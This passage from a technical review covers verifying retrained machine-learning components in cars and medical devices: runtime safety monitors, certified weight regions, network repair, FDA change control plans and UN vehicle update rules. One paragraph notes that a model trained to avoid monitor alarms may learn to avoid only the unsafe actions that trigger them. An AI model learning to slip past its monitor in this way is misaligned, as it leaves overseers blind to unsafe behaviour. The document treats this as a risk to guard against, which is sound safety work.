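The fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second when driving alone, but 18% more often when driving with the monitor. An engineer who measured the monitor's effectiveness with the second version and assumed it was the same for the fifth would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate with the monitor by 39%, averaged over all traffic conditions.

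These drivers were very immature and crashed every few kilometres, and Terrosi and colleagues do not expect the same numbers in real cars. The replay method also meant that the monitor could not cause crashes by braking needlessly. But their experiment still refutes the assumption that a monitor's measured performance always carries over to a new model. They conclude that engineers need to assess the learned component and the monitor together after every change, which is much more work than assessing them separately.

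Their result also casts doubt on training a model to avoid alarms, as Phan did. If engineers have proved that the switching logic catches every unsafe action, the model can avoid alarms only by staying within the safe region. But if the monitor misses some unsafe actions, the model may learn to avoid only those that trigger alarms.

### What to measure after each retraining

A fixed monitor does save work. Its code, inspections, unit tests, timing analysis and any proof about its baseline controller remain valid, provided that its inputs and its authority to overrule the learned component have not changed. Engineers still have to measure how the new model and the monitor perform together. Guerin (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposes three measures that fit this purpose: the safety gained by using the monitor, the hazard that remains, and the cost to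 the system's normal performance. For a retrained driving component, engineers would need at least the following:

- **The rate and kinds of unsafe requests.** The monitor's log is not enough, since it leaves out the requests that the monitor missed. A drop in interventions may mean that the model has improved or that its errors have become harder to detect.
- **The monitor's miss rate for the new model's requests.** At one unsafe request per 1,000 hours, road driving yields far too few examples to measure a miss rate of one in 10,000, so most must come from simulation. Testers should generate them with the new model, because errors they invent may be easier to catch.
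- **Errors that both parts share.** If the monitor has its own detector, testers have to check whether it misses the same objects as the retrained one.
- **Needless interventions.** A new model may drive in a bolder style that is safe but sets off the monitor. In the simulator tests with more vehicles, the false alarm rate doubled between the first and fifth versions, from 0.4% to 0.8% of time steps, which is about five steps a minute.

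An automated test bench could probably collect most of this quickly for the rotor angle estimator. For a pedestrian detector, the first two measurements require scenes where someone knows where every pedestrian was, including those that both the detector and the monitor missed.

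## Limit the update itself

Engineers have to repeat those measurements because an ordinary retraining can move the weights anywhere. They could instead set limits for the weights in advance and prove that the component keeps a stated property as long as its weights stay within them. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this. Engineers compute the set of permitted weights, called a certified update region, around the deployed version. They do this before they know what the next retraining will be for, much like a Patchlings timing buffer.

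### A box around the weights

Let θ stand for the deployed weights, φ(θ, x, y) for the model's error on an input x whose right answer is y, and δ for the highest average error that the engineers will accept. A connected region T that contains θ qualifies if

for every θ′ in T: E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ

where E is the average over all the inputs that the old task can produce. In the experiments φ is one minus the accuracy, so if δ is 0.05, any weights in the region get at least 95% of the old cases right. The definition does not mention the new data or the training method, so the guarantee holds even if somebody retrains the model on badly labelled images. A region that contains only the deployed weights would also qualify, but it would allow no update, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest region they can find.

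Searching all possible shapes is intractable, so the search is restricted to simple ones. The simplest is a box, which gives every weight a lower and an upper limit. Suppose part of a detector multiplies two features, with values 2 and 1, by the weights 3 and −1, and reports a pedestrian if the sum exceeds 4.5. The sum is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. If the first weight may vary from 2.9 to 3.1 and the second from −1.2 to −0.8, the lowest possible sum is 2 × 2.9 − 1.2 = 4.6, so every combination in the box still detects the pedestrian. If the first weight may fall to 2.8, the lowest sum is 4.4 and the proof fails.

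Interval bound propagation carries such ranges through the network layer by layer, using at most four times the computation of running the network normally. A test image counts as correct only if the lowest possible score for the right class is higher than the highest possible score for every other class. The other shape, a zonotope, is like a box with slanted sides, and it can link weights to each other. In the example, it could let the first weight fall to 2.8 whenever the second is at least −0.9.

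The search enlarges the region step by step, with a penalty that grows while the worst-case error is above δ. The largest region was not the most useful one, because the search tends to gain volume from weights that hardly affect the output while keeping the influential ones almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several regions along the way and pick the one that suits the new task best.

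During retraining, a program projects each proposed update into the region. For a box, it does this by clipping, so if training moves the first weight to 3.4, the program sets it back to 3.1 and training continues from there. If the model has to preserve several earlier tasks, the program uses the overlap of their regions.

### From test images to a guarantee

Nobody can measure the average error over all possible inputs, so the proof uses a finite set of N test images and adds a safety margin. For an error between 0 and 1, and an accepted probability β that the guarantee is wrong, the worst-case error on the test images must be no higher than

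δ − √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

With 10,000 images and β = 0.001, the margin is 1.9 percentage points. To guarantee 95% accuracy, the engineers would need a worst-case accuracy of 96.9% on those images. With 100 images, the margin would be 18.6 points.

The formula assumes that the images are independent random draws from the same distribution as the real inputs. Engineers therefore cannot use hand-picked hard cases here, although Hawkins recommends such cases for testing a stop-sign detector. They should also run the final check only on images that were not used to find the region, since a region will look better on the images used to find it.

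### Digits, photographs and hate speech

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified a whole network only for MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. The network had two convolutional layers and one final layer, with tens of thousands of weights at most. It was trained on the ten digits two at a time. In the hardest version, it had to distinguish all the digits it had been trained on so far, and its accuracy was competitive with standard methods for reducing forgetting, which offer no guarantee. Training on two pairs took 43 seconds, including 13 for computing the region, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

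The restriction can make the new task much harder to learn. In a separate experiment on the hardest version, accuracy on the second pair averaged only 20% with the basic region. Freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most to the first pair, and concentrating the search on the rest, raised it to 39%. Using a small sample of the second pair to find the weights it would need, and leaving only the most important 17.5% free to change, raised it to 73%. The results varied widely between runs. A manufacturer that already has night images could shape the region for them in the same way, but it would have to compute a new region for each kind of fault.

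Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a ResNet18 network on the first task from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then updated only its final classifier. In the language experiments, five existing language models turned texts into lists of numbers, and a single layer on top learned to recognise hate speech. They certified a region for that layer and retrained it on five other collections of texts. They did the same for sentiment in texts in several languages. They obtained useful minimum accuracies for the old task, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on the new one, but the language models themselves never changed.

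Larger networks are difficult because the calculated ranges widen with every layer, and uncertainty in an early layer passes through all the later ones. In a deep network, the limits for the early layers can become so narrow that those layers are effectively frozen.

### Repairs that act on chosen inputs

Engineers can also leave the old weights alone and add a correction for certain inputs. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) introduces one such method, REASSURE, for networks built from ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative sums and pass positive ones on unchanged. As long as the same neurons are active, the network's output is a linear function of its input. REASSURE finds the region around a faulty input where this holds and adds a small patch network that corrects the output there and fades to zero just outside.

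In Fu and Li's example, a network with two inputs should produce a value between 0 and 2, but for the inputs 0.9 and 0.9 it produces 2.6. The patch subtracts half of each input, which lowers the output to 1.7. On a small network that advises pilots how to avoid a collision, REASSURE repaired all 87 faulty regions and broke none of the 79 correct regions that Fu and Li used to check for side effects. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8%. They compared REASSURE with the method in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which gives a network one set of weights for deciding which neurons are active and another for calculating the output. That method also repaired all 87 regions, but accuracy fell to 85.6%.

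REASSURE is the closest equivalent of a task mask. Old test results remain valid for every input the patch cannot affect. However, each patch added an average of 66 parameters to a network of about 3,000, so 87 patches nearly tripled its size. Engineers would therefore have to redo the timing analysis. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) reports that REASSURE also makes the network perform considerably worse inside the repaired regions.

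For a camera, the regions are probably too small to help much, because a second photograph of the same pedestrian is likely to fall into a different one. For large networks, Fu and Li instead attach the patch to a late layer, where similar pictures produce similar values. They repaired 50 misclassified photographs in a variant of the image network AlexNet with about 60 million parameters, and accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3%. But the patch is then limited to a region of the network's internal values, so engineers can no longer say which pictures it affects.

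### Proofs about the difference between two versions

Engineers can also retrain freely and then try to prove that the new network's outputs stay close to the old one's. Analysing each network separately works badly, because a proof that both outputs lie between 0 and 10 still allows them to differ by 10. *ReluDiff* (2020) therefore tracks the difference through both networks, layer by layer. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates the benefit with two identical copies of a network, for which this calculation gives a difference of zero.

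In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) compared original neural networks with pruned versions, which had some weights removed and were sometimes trained further. For digit recognition, their tool proved in 352 cases that the two networks' outputs stayed within a set distance of each other, while the best general-purpose tool proved this in 175. The tool's advantage may shrink as the two networks' weights diverge.

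Close outputs can still lead to opposite decisions. If the old detector scores a scene 0.51 for "pedestrian" and 0.49 for "background", and the new one reverses the two numbers, each score has changed by only 0.02 but the car no longer detects the pedestrian. Teuber and colleagues show that tracking the difference between two networks does not help prove that they always choose the same class. They propose proving agreement only where the old network is confident, for example at least 90% sure. This would preserve many good decisions, but also confident mistakes. If the old detector was 95% sure that an unlit road was empty when somebody was crossing it, the engineers want the new one to disagree.

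Difference proofs make more sense for a component that outputs a physical quantity, such as the network that estimates a motor's rotor angle. Engineers who assess the motor control could directly use a proof that the new estimate always stays within 2 degrees of the old one for any permitted current and voltage.

### Reusing the old proof

Engineers who have already proved a property of the deployed network may be able to reuse most of that proof. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, start from a proof that records, for each layer, a range that its values cannot leave. After fine-tuning, they check separately for each new layer whether inputs within the previous layer's old range always produce outputs within this layer's old range. For example, if the old range for a neuron ends at 12 and the new weights can produce at most 11, the old proof still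 applies from that point on, provided that the later layers pass the same check.

Cheng, who worked at the car supplier DENSO, and Yan tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car that follows a track by camera. They fine-tuned its network four times in succession. The new proofs took 4% to 38% as long as the original ones, assuming computers check the parts in parallel. In the worst case, the check fails at the first layer and engineers may have to verify the whole network again. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) instead reuses the way the verifier split the original problem into cases.

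For the model car, Cheng and Yan kept the weights of the convolutional layers fixed and verified only the layers after them, so the proof did not begin at the camera. They took the permitted inputs to those later layers from values recorded on the track, plus a buffer. They attribute this approach mainly to the limits of the verification tools at the time.

### The largest networks so far

By 2026 researchers had applied provable repair to Transformers, the type of network behind most large AI models. *RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing method, PRoViT, on a vision Transformer with 12 blocks and about 85 million weights. To keep the calculation manageable, PRoViT changes only the final layer, which has about 154,000 weights for 200 image classes, or less than 0.2% of the total. The paper's own method searches for better weights deeper in the network and corrected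 74.7% of the targeted errors on average, but without a proof.

In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) repair the second-to-last layer of Transformers that classify text. Their guarantee covers two lists of examples, those the repair should correct and those it should leave alone. The guarantee relies on an approximation that is accurate only for small changes, so they check the result on the real network afterwards.

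| Method | Largest network | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Certified region for all weights, by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues | Three-layer digit classifier | Average accuracy on the old digits |
| Certified region for the last part only, by the same group | ResNet18 and language models | Average accuracy on the old task, if the rest stays frozen |
| Local patch, by Fu and Li | AlexNet variant, 60 million parameters | The faulty pictures, with side effects limited only among internal values |
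| Repair of listed examples, tested by Ishimoto and colleagues | Vision Transformer, about 85 million weights | The listed pictures |
| Difference proof, by Teuber and colleagues | Small networks for digits, aircraft and particle physics | Limited ranges of inputs |
| Proof reuse, by Cheng and Yan | Camera network of a model car | The layers after the convolutional ones |

Nvidia's Alpamayo has about 2 billion parameters even after compression for use in a car, more than 20 times as many as the vision Transformer. None of these methods comes close to certifying changes to all the weights of a model that large. Compression also complicates repair. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), repair tools usually search over continuous values and then round the result, so engineers need to check that the rounded weights in the car still have the property.

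### Could weights count as calibration data?

A certified box has the same form as the permitted range that engineers can verify in advance under Annex C of ISO 26262 Part 6. A program could check all the new weights against their limits in seconds, and an error-detecting code could protect the stored weights as it protects a slip threshold. The box is better than the usual evidence in one respect, because the interval calculation covers every combination of weights in the box, including unknown interactions, while engineers who calibrate twenty ordinary parameters rely on knowing which ones interact.

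However, the annex also requires engineers to specify what each value is for. An engineer can write that antilock braking lowers the pressure when slip exceeds 15%, and a reviewer can judge whether 10% to 20% is a sensible range. Nobody could write such an entry for one weight among millions. The weight's limits might be 0.112 and 0.119 because a search around the deployed weights stopped at those values, and they are valid only while all the other weights stay within their own limits. A reviewer can check the calculation but can't judge whether the range is sensible.

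A manufacturer could perhaps treat the full set of weights as a single calibration item. The region would be its permitted range, and the certified property, such as at least 95% accuracy on the old task, would be its specified effect. This seems a reasonable reading of the annex, which the third edition may extend to machine learning. But the ASIL of a pedestrian detector's weights would depend on the requirement that the car brakes for pedestrians, and average accuracy is a poor measure of whether it does.

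### Testing the guarantee on a pedestrian detector

Suppose the deployed detector misses 300 of 10,000 test pedestrians, and the engineers certify a region in which no version misses more than 500. An update in that region could miss 500 pedestrians that the deployed version detected, for example most of the children in the test set, and still satisfy the guarantee. Each miss would be a pass-to-fail case, a test that the deployed version passes and the update fails. An update that missed only 250 pedestrians would look better overall, but the deployed version could have detected all 250.

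The engineers could certify each driving condition separately and use the overlap of the regions, but they would soon run out of images. Hawkins's stop-sign detector had about 52,000 images and 1,728 combinations of conditions, or about 30 images per combination if spread evenly. The margin for 30 images, again with β = 0.001, is 34 percentage points, so a measured worst-case accuracy of 99% would guarantee only 65%. The overlap of so many regions would also allow only small changes to the weights.

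The guarantee also applies only to the kind of images in the sample. If the old night images came mostly from lit streets, the region preserves the detector's accuracy on lit streets but provides almost no information about unlit ones. The same problem arises when the manufacturer changes the camera or starts selling the car in another country.

Average accuracy predicts outcomes even less well when a system's own actions determine what it meets next. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) extended certified regions to such decisions. In one experiment, a program learned to cross a frozen lake, a four-by-four grid with holes in the ice, and was then retrained for a lake with the holes in other places. After ordinary retraining, it still chose a safe move in 88% of the dangerous positions on the first lake, but only 10% of its crossings there were safe, because a single wrong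 move on its usual route was enough to fail. After retraining within a certified region, all its crossings of the first lake were safe, and it learned the second lake just as well.

To get this guarantee, Anisimov and colleagues had to list every position where some move could lead into a hole, and mark the safe moves. This is easy for 16 squares, but nobody can list every dangerous traffic situation. Closed-loop proofs also exist for control systems with a few measured quantities. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) describes how to repair such a proof when a new obstacle appears. On two benchmarks, the repair took 8 to 15 seconds when it could rework a region of about the default size, but failed when the region was 60% of that size.

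The certified region of weights can also be too small to contain a fix. For example, a detector may miss people in dark clothing because its early layers do not pick up the faint contrast, and later layers cannot recover that information. In a deep network, the region allows almost no change to the early layers, so the weights that would fix the fault may lie outside it. Anisimov and colleagues state that their guarantee does not ensure that the region contains a policy that can do the new task. Engineers can check by training inside the region and testing the result on the night images. If the detector still misses people, they have to leave the region and give up the guarantee.

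Even when the fix fits within the limit, the certificate offers only a modest saving to a car maker that still has its old test images. It replaces a test of average accuracy that a computer can easily repeat, but the expensive tests with a moving car remain. The certificate would be more useful to a supplier that no longer has the old data, or one that lets its customers fine-tune a model and wants to guarantee a minimum accuracy whatever they do.

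## Approve the update procedure in advance

Engineers who cannot set useful limits for a model's weights can still decide in advance how they will retrain and test the model. A regulator could review that procedure once, together with the kinds of change it covers. The manufacturer could then release any update that stays within the agreed limits and passes the agreed tests. Nobody has to predict what a retraining will change, as is also true of a full re-assessment.

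The most developed scheme of this kind covers medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device.

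### What a change control plan contains

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts. One of its hypothetical examples is intensive care software that monitors signals such as blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists a few specific changes. For the patient monitor, the manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms while keeping the share of real emergencies it detects within a set margin of the original.

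The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from other hospitals. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and compares each new version with both the previous version and the original. Without the comparison with the original, small losses could add up. If each update may be 2 percentage points worse than the last, five updates could lose 10 points even though each one passes. If a version fails and the manufacturer cannot trace the failure to something outside the plan, it has to record the result and drop the change.

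In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how the tests control those risks, and considers how the changes affect each other and their combined effect.

Both the change and the method have to match the plan. In one of FDA's scenarios, the retrained monitor turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new authorisation to advertise this, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In another, a manufacturer makes a planned change to ventilator software but has to determine the right answers for its test cases differently than the plan specified, so it also needs a new authorisation. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current edition, keeps the same three parts.

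The manufacturer still has to produce the evidence it would otherwise have submitted, so a plan removes the wait for a regulator's review but little of the testing.

### Fibresolve's second version

Imvaria's Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Its result is either "suggestive" or "inconclusive", and specialists consider it along with their other findings. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024.

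In a clearance letter of 7 November, FDA (2025) accepted Imvaria's plan for three kinds of change: a new model architecture, new training data, and additional inputs such as age, sex and lung function. For each change, Imvaria must show that the new version is at least equivalent to the previous one, by the same statistical standards as in the original application.

Version 2 adds a second network that uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as well as the scan. If these details are missing, the system uses version 1 alone. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, a team that includes Imvaria's chief executive, ran both versions on the 300 patients from the original study (*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, 2026).

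| Correct results | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The plan allowed version 2 to be at most 10 percentage points worse on either measure, after an allowance for sampling error, and version 2 passed easily. The two versions disagreed on 10 patients. The totals imply that version 2 was right on eight of them and version 1 on the other two, so the update caused two pass-to-fail cases. Both were among the 137 patients with thin-slice scans, the only kind for which FDA authorised the device.

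Version 2 corrected eight errors and made two new ones, which is a good result. But the pass mark, like the average accuracy in a certified update region, allows new errors if enough corrections offset them. Version 2 could have missed eight of the 34 patients that version 1 found, detected eight others and still passed, unless the losses showed up in one of the subgroups that Imvaria also checks.

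The evidence for the update also has the weaknesses of the original evidence. In its review of the first version, *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, FDA disagreed with how Imvaria had set the study's main targets, warned that scans made between 2005 and 2018 might not represent modern equipment, and required a further study with modern scans after release. Imvaria tested version 2 on the same old scans, so its success does not remove the doubt about modern equipment. Reusing one test set also makes it less reliable, hardly at all after one update but possibly enough to matter after ten, because developers learn which changes score well on those particular patients.

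### How manufacturers use the plans

Few manufacturers have such a plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). For 72% of the plans, the researchers found all four elements they sought: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way to notify users. They called the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and could not identify the cause.

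*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 170 devices with plans by April 2026, including devices without AI. It examined the public summaries for 34 radiology AI devices and found no mention of continuous performance monitoring or of a threshold that would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain both, since companies can keep trade secrets out of the summaries, but a hospital cannot check. Both studies reviewed only documents and did not measure whether updates released under a plan were safer or more harmful than other updates.

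### What car regulators check

Vehicle law has no close equivalent of the FDA plan. In Europe, Japan and many other places that apply the UN vehicle regulations, an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) adds rules for later software updates, including those made in a workshop (itemis, *UNECE R156*). Zastrow (2021), presenting the regulation for the carmaker Stellantis, said it aims to ensure that a vehicle's software complies with the type approval and stays compliant.

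The manufacturer needs a software update management system, which is a documented set of processes for preparing, checking and delivering updates. The authority audits these processes and issues a certificate that is valid for at most three years. For each update, the manufacturer then has to consider whether:

- entries in the approval documents need to change
- the earlier test results no longer cover the modified vehicle
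- changes to the vehicle's functions affect its type approval

The manufacturer also records which systems the update may affect and confirms that the update has passed verification and validation. If the update affects the type approval, the manufacturer must return to the authority, which may require new tests. Otherwise, the manufacturer can release the update without asking the authority. Each approved system can have a software identification number, which UL's *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156* describes as a dedicated identifier for the software relevant to type approval. An inspector can use the number to check whether a car's software matches its approval, but it doesn't indicate how well the software drives.

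The second question in the list is difficult for a retrained pedestrian detector. Its old test results come from a model that the car no longer runs. On a strict reading, they do not cover the new model, and the manufacturer must repeat the tests. On a looser reading, they still apply as long as the emergency braking system does the same job and should still pass the approval tests. The regulation does not settle which reading applies to learned components. The manufacturer makes the first judgement, and it wants to release the update.

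ISO 24089, published in 2023, is a voluntary standard on the same subject. It covers the organisation, the project, the servers, the update package and the delivery campaign. A company that follows it should send the right file to the right cars and be able to handle a failed installation. It does not cover the development of the vehicle functions themselves, which falls under other standards such as ISO 26262.

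The UN rules on automated driving cover the system's behaviour in more depth than Regulation 156 and require much more evidence about the first version. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, and Regulation 171 covers assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Under both, authorities examine the manufacturer's safety documentation and test the system before approving it. In January 2026, the responsible UN working party adopted the text for a broader regulation on automated driving systems, which relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests and reports from cars in use. For later versions, as under Regulation 156, the manufacturer has to work out whether the change affects the approval.

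China's controls depend on the type of update. A 2022 notice from a centre under the industry ministry requires manufacturers to file every over-the-air update before they send it. If an update changes performance in areas such as safety or energy use, they must also submit test evidence. If it concerns automated driving at Level 3 or above, where the driver may stop supervising under certain conditions, they need the ministry's approval. Ordinary driver assistance is Level 2, so a retrained model for it would normally need a filing and evidence but no approval. In February 2025, the ministry and the market regulator told manufacturers not to send updates without filing them and not to use updates to hide defects that call for a recall. GB 44496, a mandatory standard similar to Regulation 156, has applied to new models since January 2026.

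| Rules | What the authority reviews in advance | Does it approve each update? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | The device, the planned changes and the tests | Not if the update follows the plan |
| UN Regulation 156 | The manufacturer's update process | Only if the update affects the type approval |
| ISO 24089 | Nothing, as the standard is voluntary | No |
| UN rules on automated driving | The driving system and the manufacturer's safety management | Only if the update affects the type approval |
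| Chinese update rules | The filing, with test evidence for some updates | Only for Level 3 and above |

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars. The road safety regulator does not approve updates beforehand but can order a recall afterwards.

Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act resembles the FDA plan. A high-risk AI system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the provider defined and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed this definition has to be. The rule does not apply directly to cars, because Article 2(2) exempts products under EU type-approval law from nearly all of the Act. The European Commission must take the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle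 rules on AI, but those requirements do not include Article 43(4).

### A plan for the pedestrian detector

Under an FDA-style scheme, a car manufacturer could agree on a plan for its pedestrian detector with the authority before the first sale. The plan might allow retraining on new images from the same camera, in countries and driving conditions the authority has already approved. A new camera would need separate approval, as would using the detector on unlit roads where it had been switched off. Each new version would have to reach a minimum score in every listed condition, stay within a set margin of both the previous and the original version, and pass a fixed set of tests in a moving car.

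This plan would probably let the manufacturer release the improvement from the 20,000 night images sooner, but it doesn't protect against harm that nobody thought to test for. A new version could start missing all 50 wheelchair users in the test set and still pass if it also detected 100 more people in dark clothing. A separate pass mark for wheelchair users would catch this, but only if somebody had labelled the wheelchairs and written it into the plan.

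The plan could require engineers to examine every pass-to-fail case, whatever its category. Someone looking through the 50 pictures would soon notice the wheelchairs. This check is valuable and takes little work, but it cannot help with a kind of pedestrian that is missing from the test set.

FDA's guidance partly addresses such surprises by suggesting that manufacturers test unusual cases and high-risk groups, monitor devices after release, and consider in advance when to return to an earlier version. These measures suit Fibresolve better than emergency braking. FDA accepted Fibresolve's high rate of false alarms partly because specialists review its results before treating anyone. No specialist can review a braking decision in the second before an impact, so a car needs stricter pass marks and more testing before release.

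### How much to trust a good process

Regulation 156 includes no agreed pass marks for the next model, so it depends more on the manufacturer's process than the FDA plan does. A company can train its staff well, keep perfect records and still release a detector that misses wheelchairs.

FDA had to decide how far to trust a manufacturer's record when the radiology company Harrison.ai petitioned it in October 2025. Harrison.ai proposed that companies with one cleared product could release others of the same type without review if they met extra conditions, including monitoring after release. The company's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* argues that the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, while AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks, and it blames regulation for the gap. Delaying car software updates also has drawbacks.

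FDA refused the exemption request on 1 April 2026, citing among other things the limits of monitoring after release, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. It reasoned that one clearance does not show that a company is proficient in the processes it used, or that those processes would suit its next product. Its most telling evidence, reported by Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, concerned one type of detection software. Over several years, FDA had put on hold every application of this type that it later cleared, each time partly because of deficient performance tests or results. Many of these companies already had an authorised product. The applications were for products under full review, not for updates under a plan, but they show that experienced manufacturers often submit inadequate tests when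 nobody has agreed the tests with them beforehand.

The FDA recommended change control plans to the petitioner instead. Manufacturers that use these plans seem satisfied with the compromise. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that comparing two versions on known cases is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for each revision, and that improvements could previously take years to reach patients.

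Governments have also been cautious about relying on each other's audits of car manufacturers. At a UN meeting recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, several delegations opposed automatic mutual recognition of management system certificates, although industry representatives saw situations where it could help.

Car regulators could keep the audit and add the part of the FDA model that concerns the product, in which the authority agrees in advance on the pass marks that each new version must meet. An independent laboratory could hold the test images, replace some of them regularly and report only the results, so that developers could not gradually fit their models to the test. The laboratory could also add newly discovered hazards to the test set without waiting for the manufacturer to revise its plan.

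## How far the effects of a retraining spread

An authority that agrees pass marks with a manufacturer has to decide how much of a component's behaviour to test after each retraining. That depends on whether retraining to fix one fault also changes unrelated behaviour.

### A brake rule with two weights

The output of a learned component with two weights can be calculated by hand. The component multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight, adds the results and brakes if the sum is above 0. The deployed weights are 1.0 and −0.6.

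In case A the inputs are 0.5 and 1.0, and the car should brake. The score is 1.0 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 1.0 = −0.10, so the car does not brake. The developers use a simple form of training that adds a fraction of the missed case's inputs to the weights. They add 0.2 × A, which is 0.1 and 0.2, so the weights change from 1.0 and −0.6 to 1.1 and −0.4. Case A now scores +0.15, and the car brakes.

Case C has inputs −0.3 and −0.7, and the car should brake here too. The deployed weights gave C a score of −0.30 + 0.42 = +0.12, so the car braked correctly. The new weights give it −0.33 + 0.28 = −0.05, so the car no longer brakes. C has become a pass-to-fail case, even though the developers never used it in the retraining.

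Adding η × A to the weights changes the score of any input x by

η × (A₁x₁ + A₂x₂)

For C, this is 0.2 × (−0.15 − 0.70) = −0.17. Only inputs that make the bracket exactly zero, such as 1.0 and −0.5, keep their old score. All other scores go up or down, and a decision changes if the old score was close enough to 0. In a neural network, the formula holds approximately for one small training step, with the output's sensitivity to each weight in place of the inputs.

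The rule is capable of handling both cases. In this table, distance means the straight-line distance from the deployed weights:

| Weights | Distance | Score of A | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, −0.6 (deployed) | 0 | −0.10 | +0.12 |
| 1.1, −0.4 (trained on A alone) | 0.22 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| 1.05, −0.5 (halfway between those two) | 0.11 | +0.025 | +0.035 |
| 2.2, −1.0 | 1.26 | +0.10 | +0.04 |
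| 3.1, −1.5 | 2.28 | +0.05 | +0.12 |

The weights in the last row leave C's score unchanged, even though they are ten times as far from the deployed weights as the ones that broke C. Developers have no reason to prefer any of the last three rows unless they include C, or something like it, in the training or the tests.

### Counting the cases that get worse

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, a paper from Amazon on image classifiers, named such cases negative flips and argued that reducing them can matter as much in practice as reducing the overall error. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) gives the usual measure, the negative flip rate. For N test cases with inputs xᵢ and right answers yᵢ, it is

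(1/N) × the number of cases where f_old(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f_new(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ

The negative flip rate, the share of images that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, can vary widely even when accuracy stays the same. Suppose the old and new versions of a detector are each right on 9,500 of 10,000 images. If they make the same mistakes, the rate is zero. If their mistakes are unrelated, the new version fails on about 475 images that the old one got right.

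Yan and colleagues trained the new model to imitate the old one, giving extra weight to examples the old one had classified correctly. The aim was to preserve its successes without copying its mistakes. They reduced negative flips (examples the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong) further, with no loss of accuracy, when the old model was an ensemble of several networks, though a car's computer may not have room for an ensemble.

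Mixing old data with new does not solve the problem by itself. *Backward Compatibility* reports a high negative flip rate when a model is updated in the obvious way, by starting again from the general pretrained model and fine-tuning it on all the old and new data together. Its remedy is to use weights between the old model's and the new model's. In the brake rule, the halfway point happens to handle both cases, but this is not guaranteed in general.

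Cases near the decision threshold, such as C, which scored only +0.12, are the most vulnerable. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that the problem grows when developers add new classes to an image classifier, because this leaves less margin around the old ones. A detector retrained to recognise e-scooter riders as a separate class could therefore miss some pedestrians it used to detect.

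According to a short survey in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), some researchers require the negative flip rate of an update to be zero or stay below a set limit. In practice they relax this constraint and train the new model to imitate the old one as well as to fit the data. Others keep the old model running and, for each input, choose between the two models' answers or combine them. For a pedestrian detector, the method of choosing would then need a safety argument.

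Work on updating detectors in vehicles still often relies on averages. *AdaptAV* (Zhu, Ungrupulithaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a vehicle sends video to the cloud, which labels it with a large detector and retrains the small detector that the vehicle uses. On a set of recordings that neither detector had seen before, retraining raised the small detector's average precision for cars from 0.6% to nearly 60%. Average precision combines missed objects and false alarms in one score. Even a gain this large does not rule out that the new detector misses some cars that the old one found.

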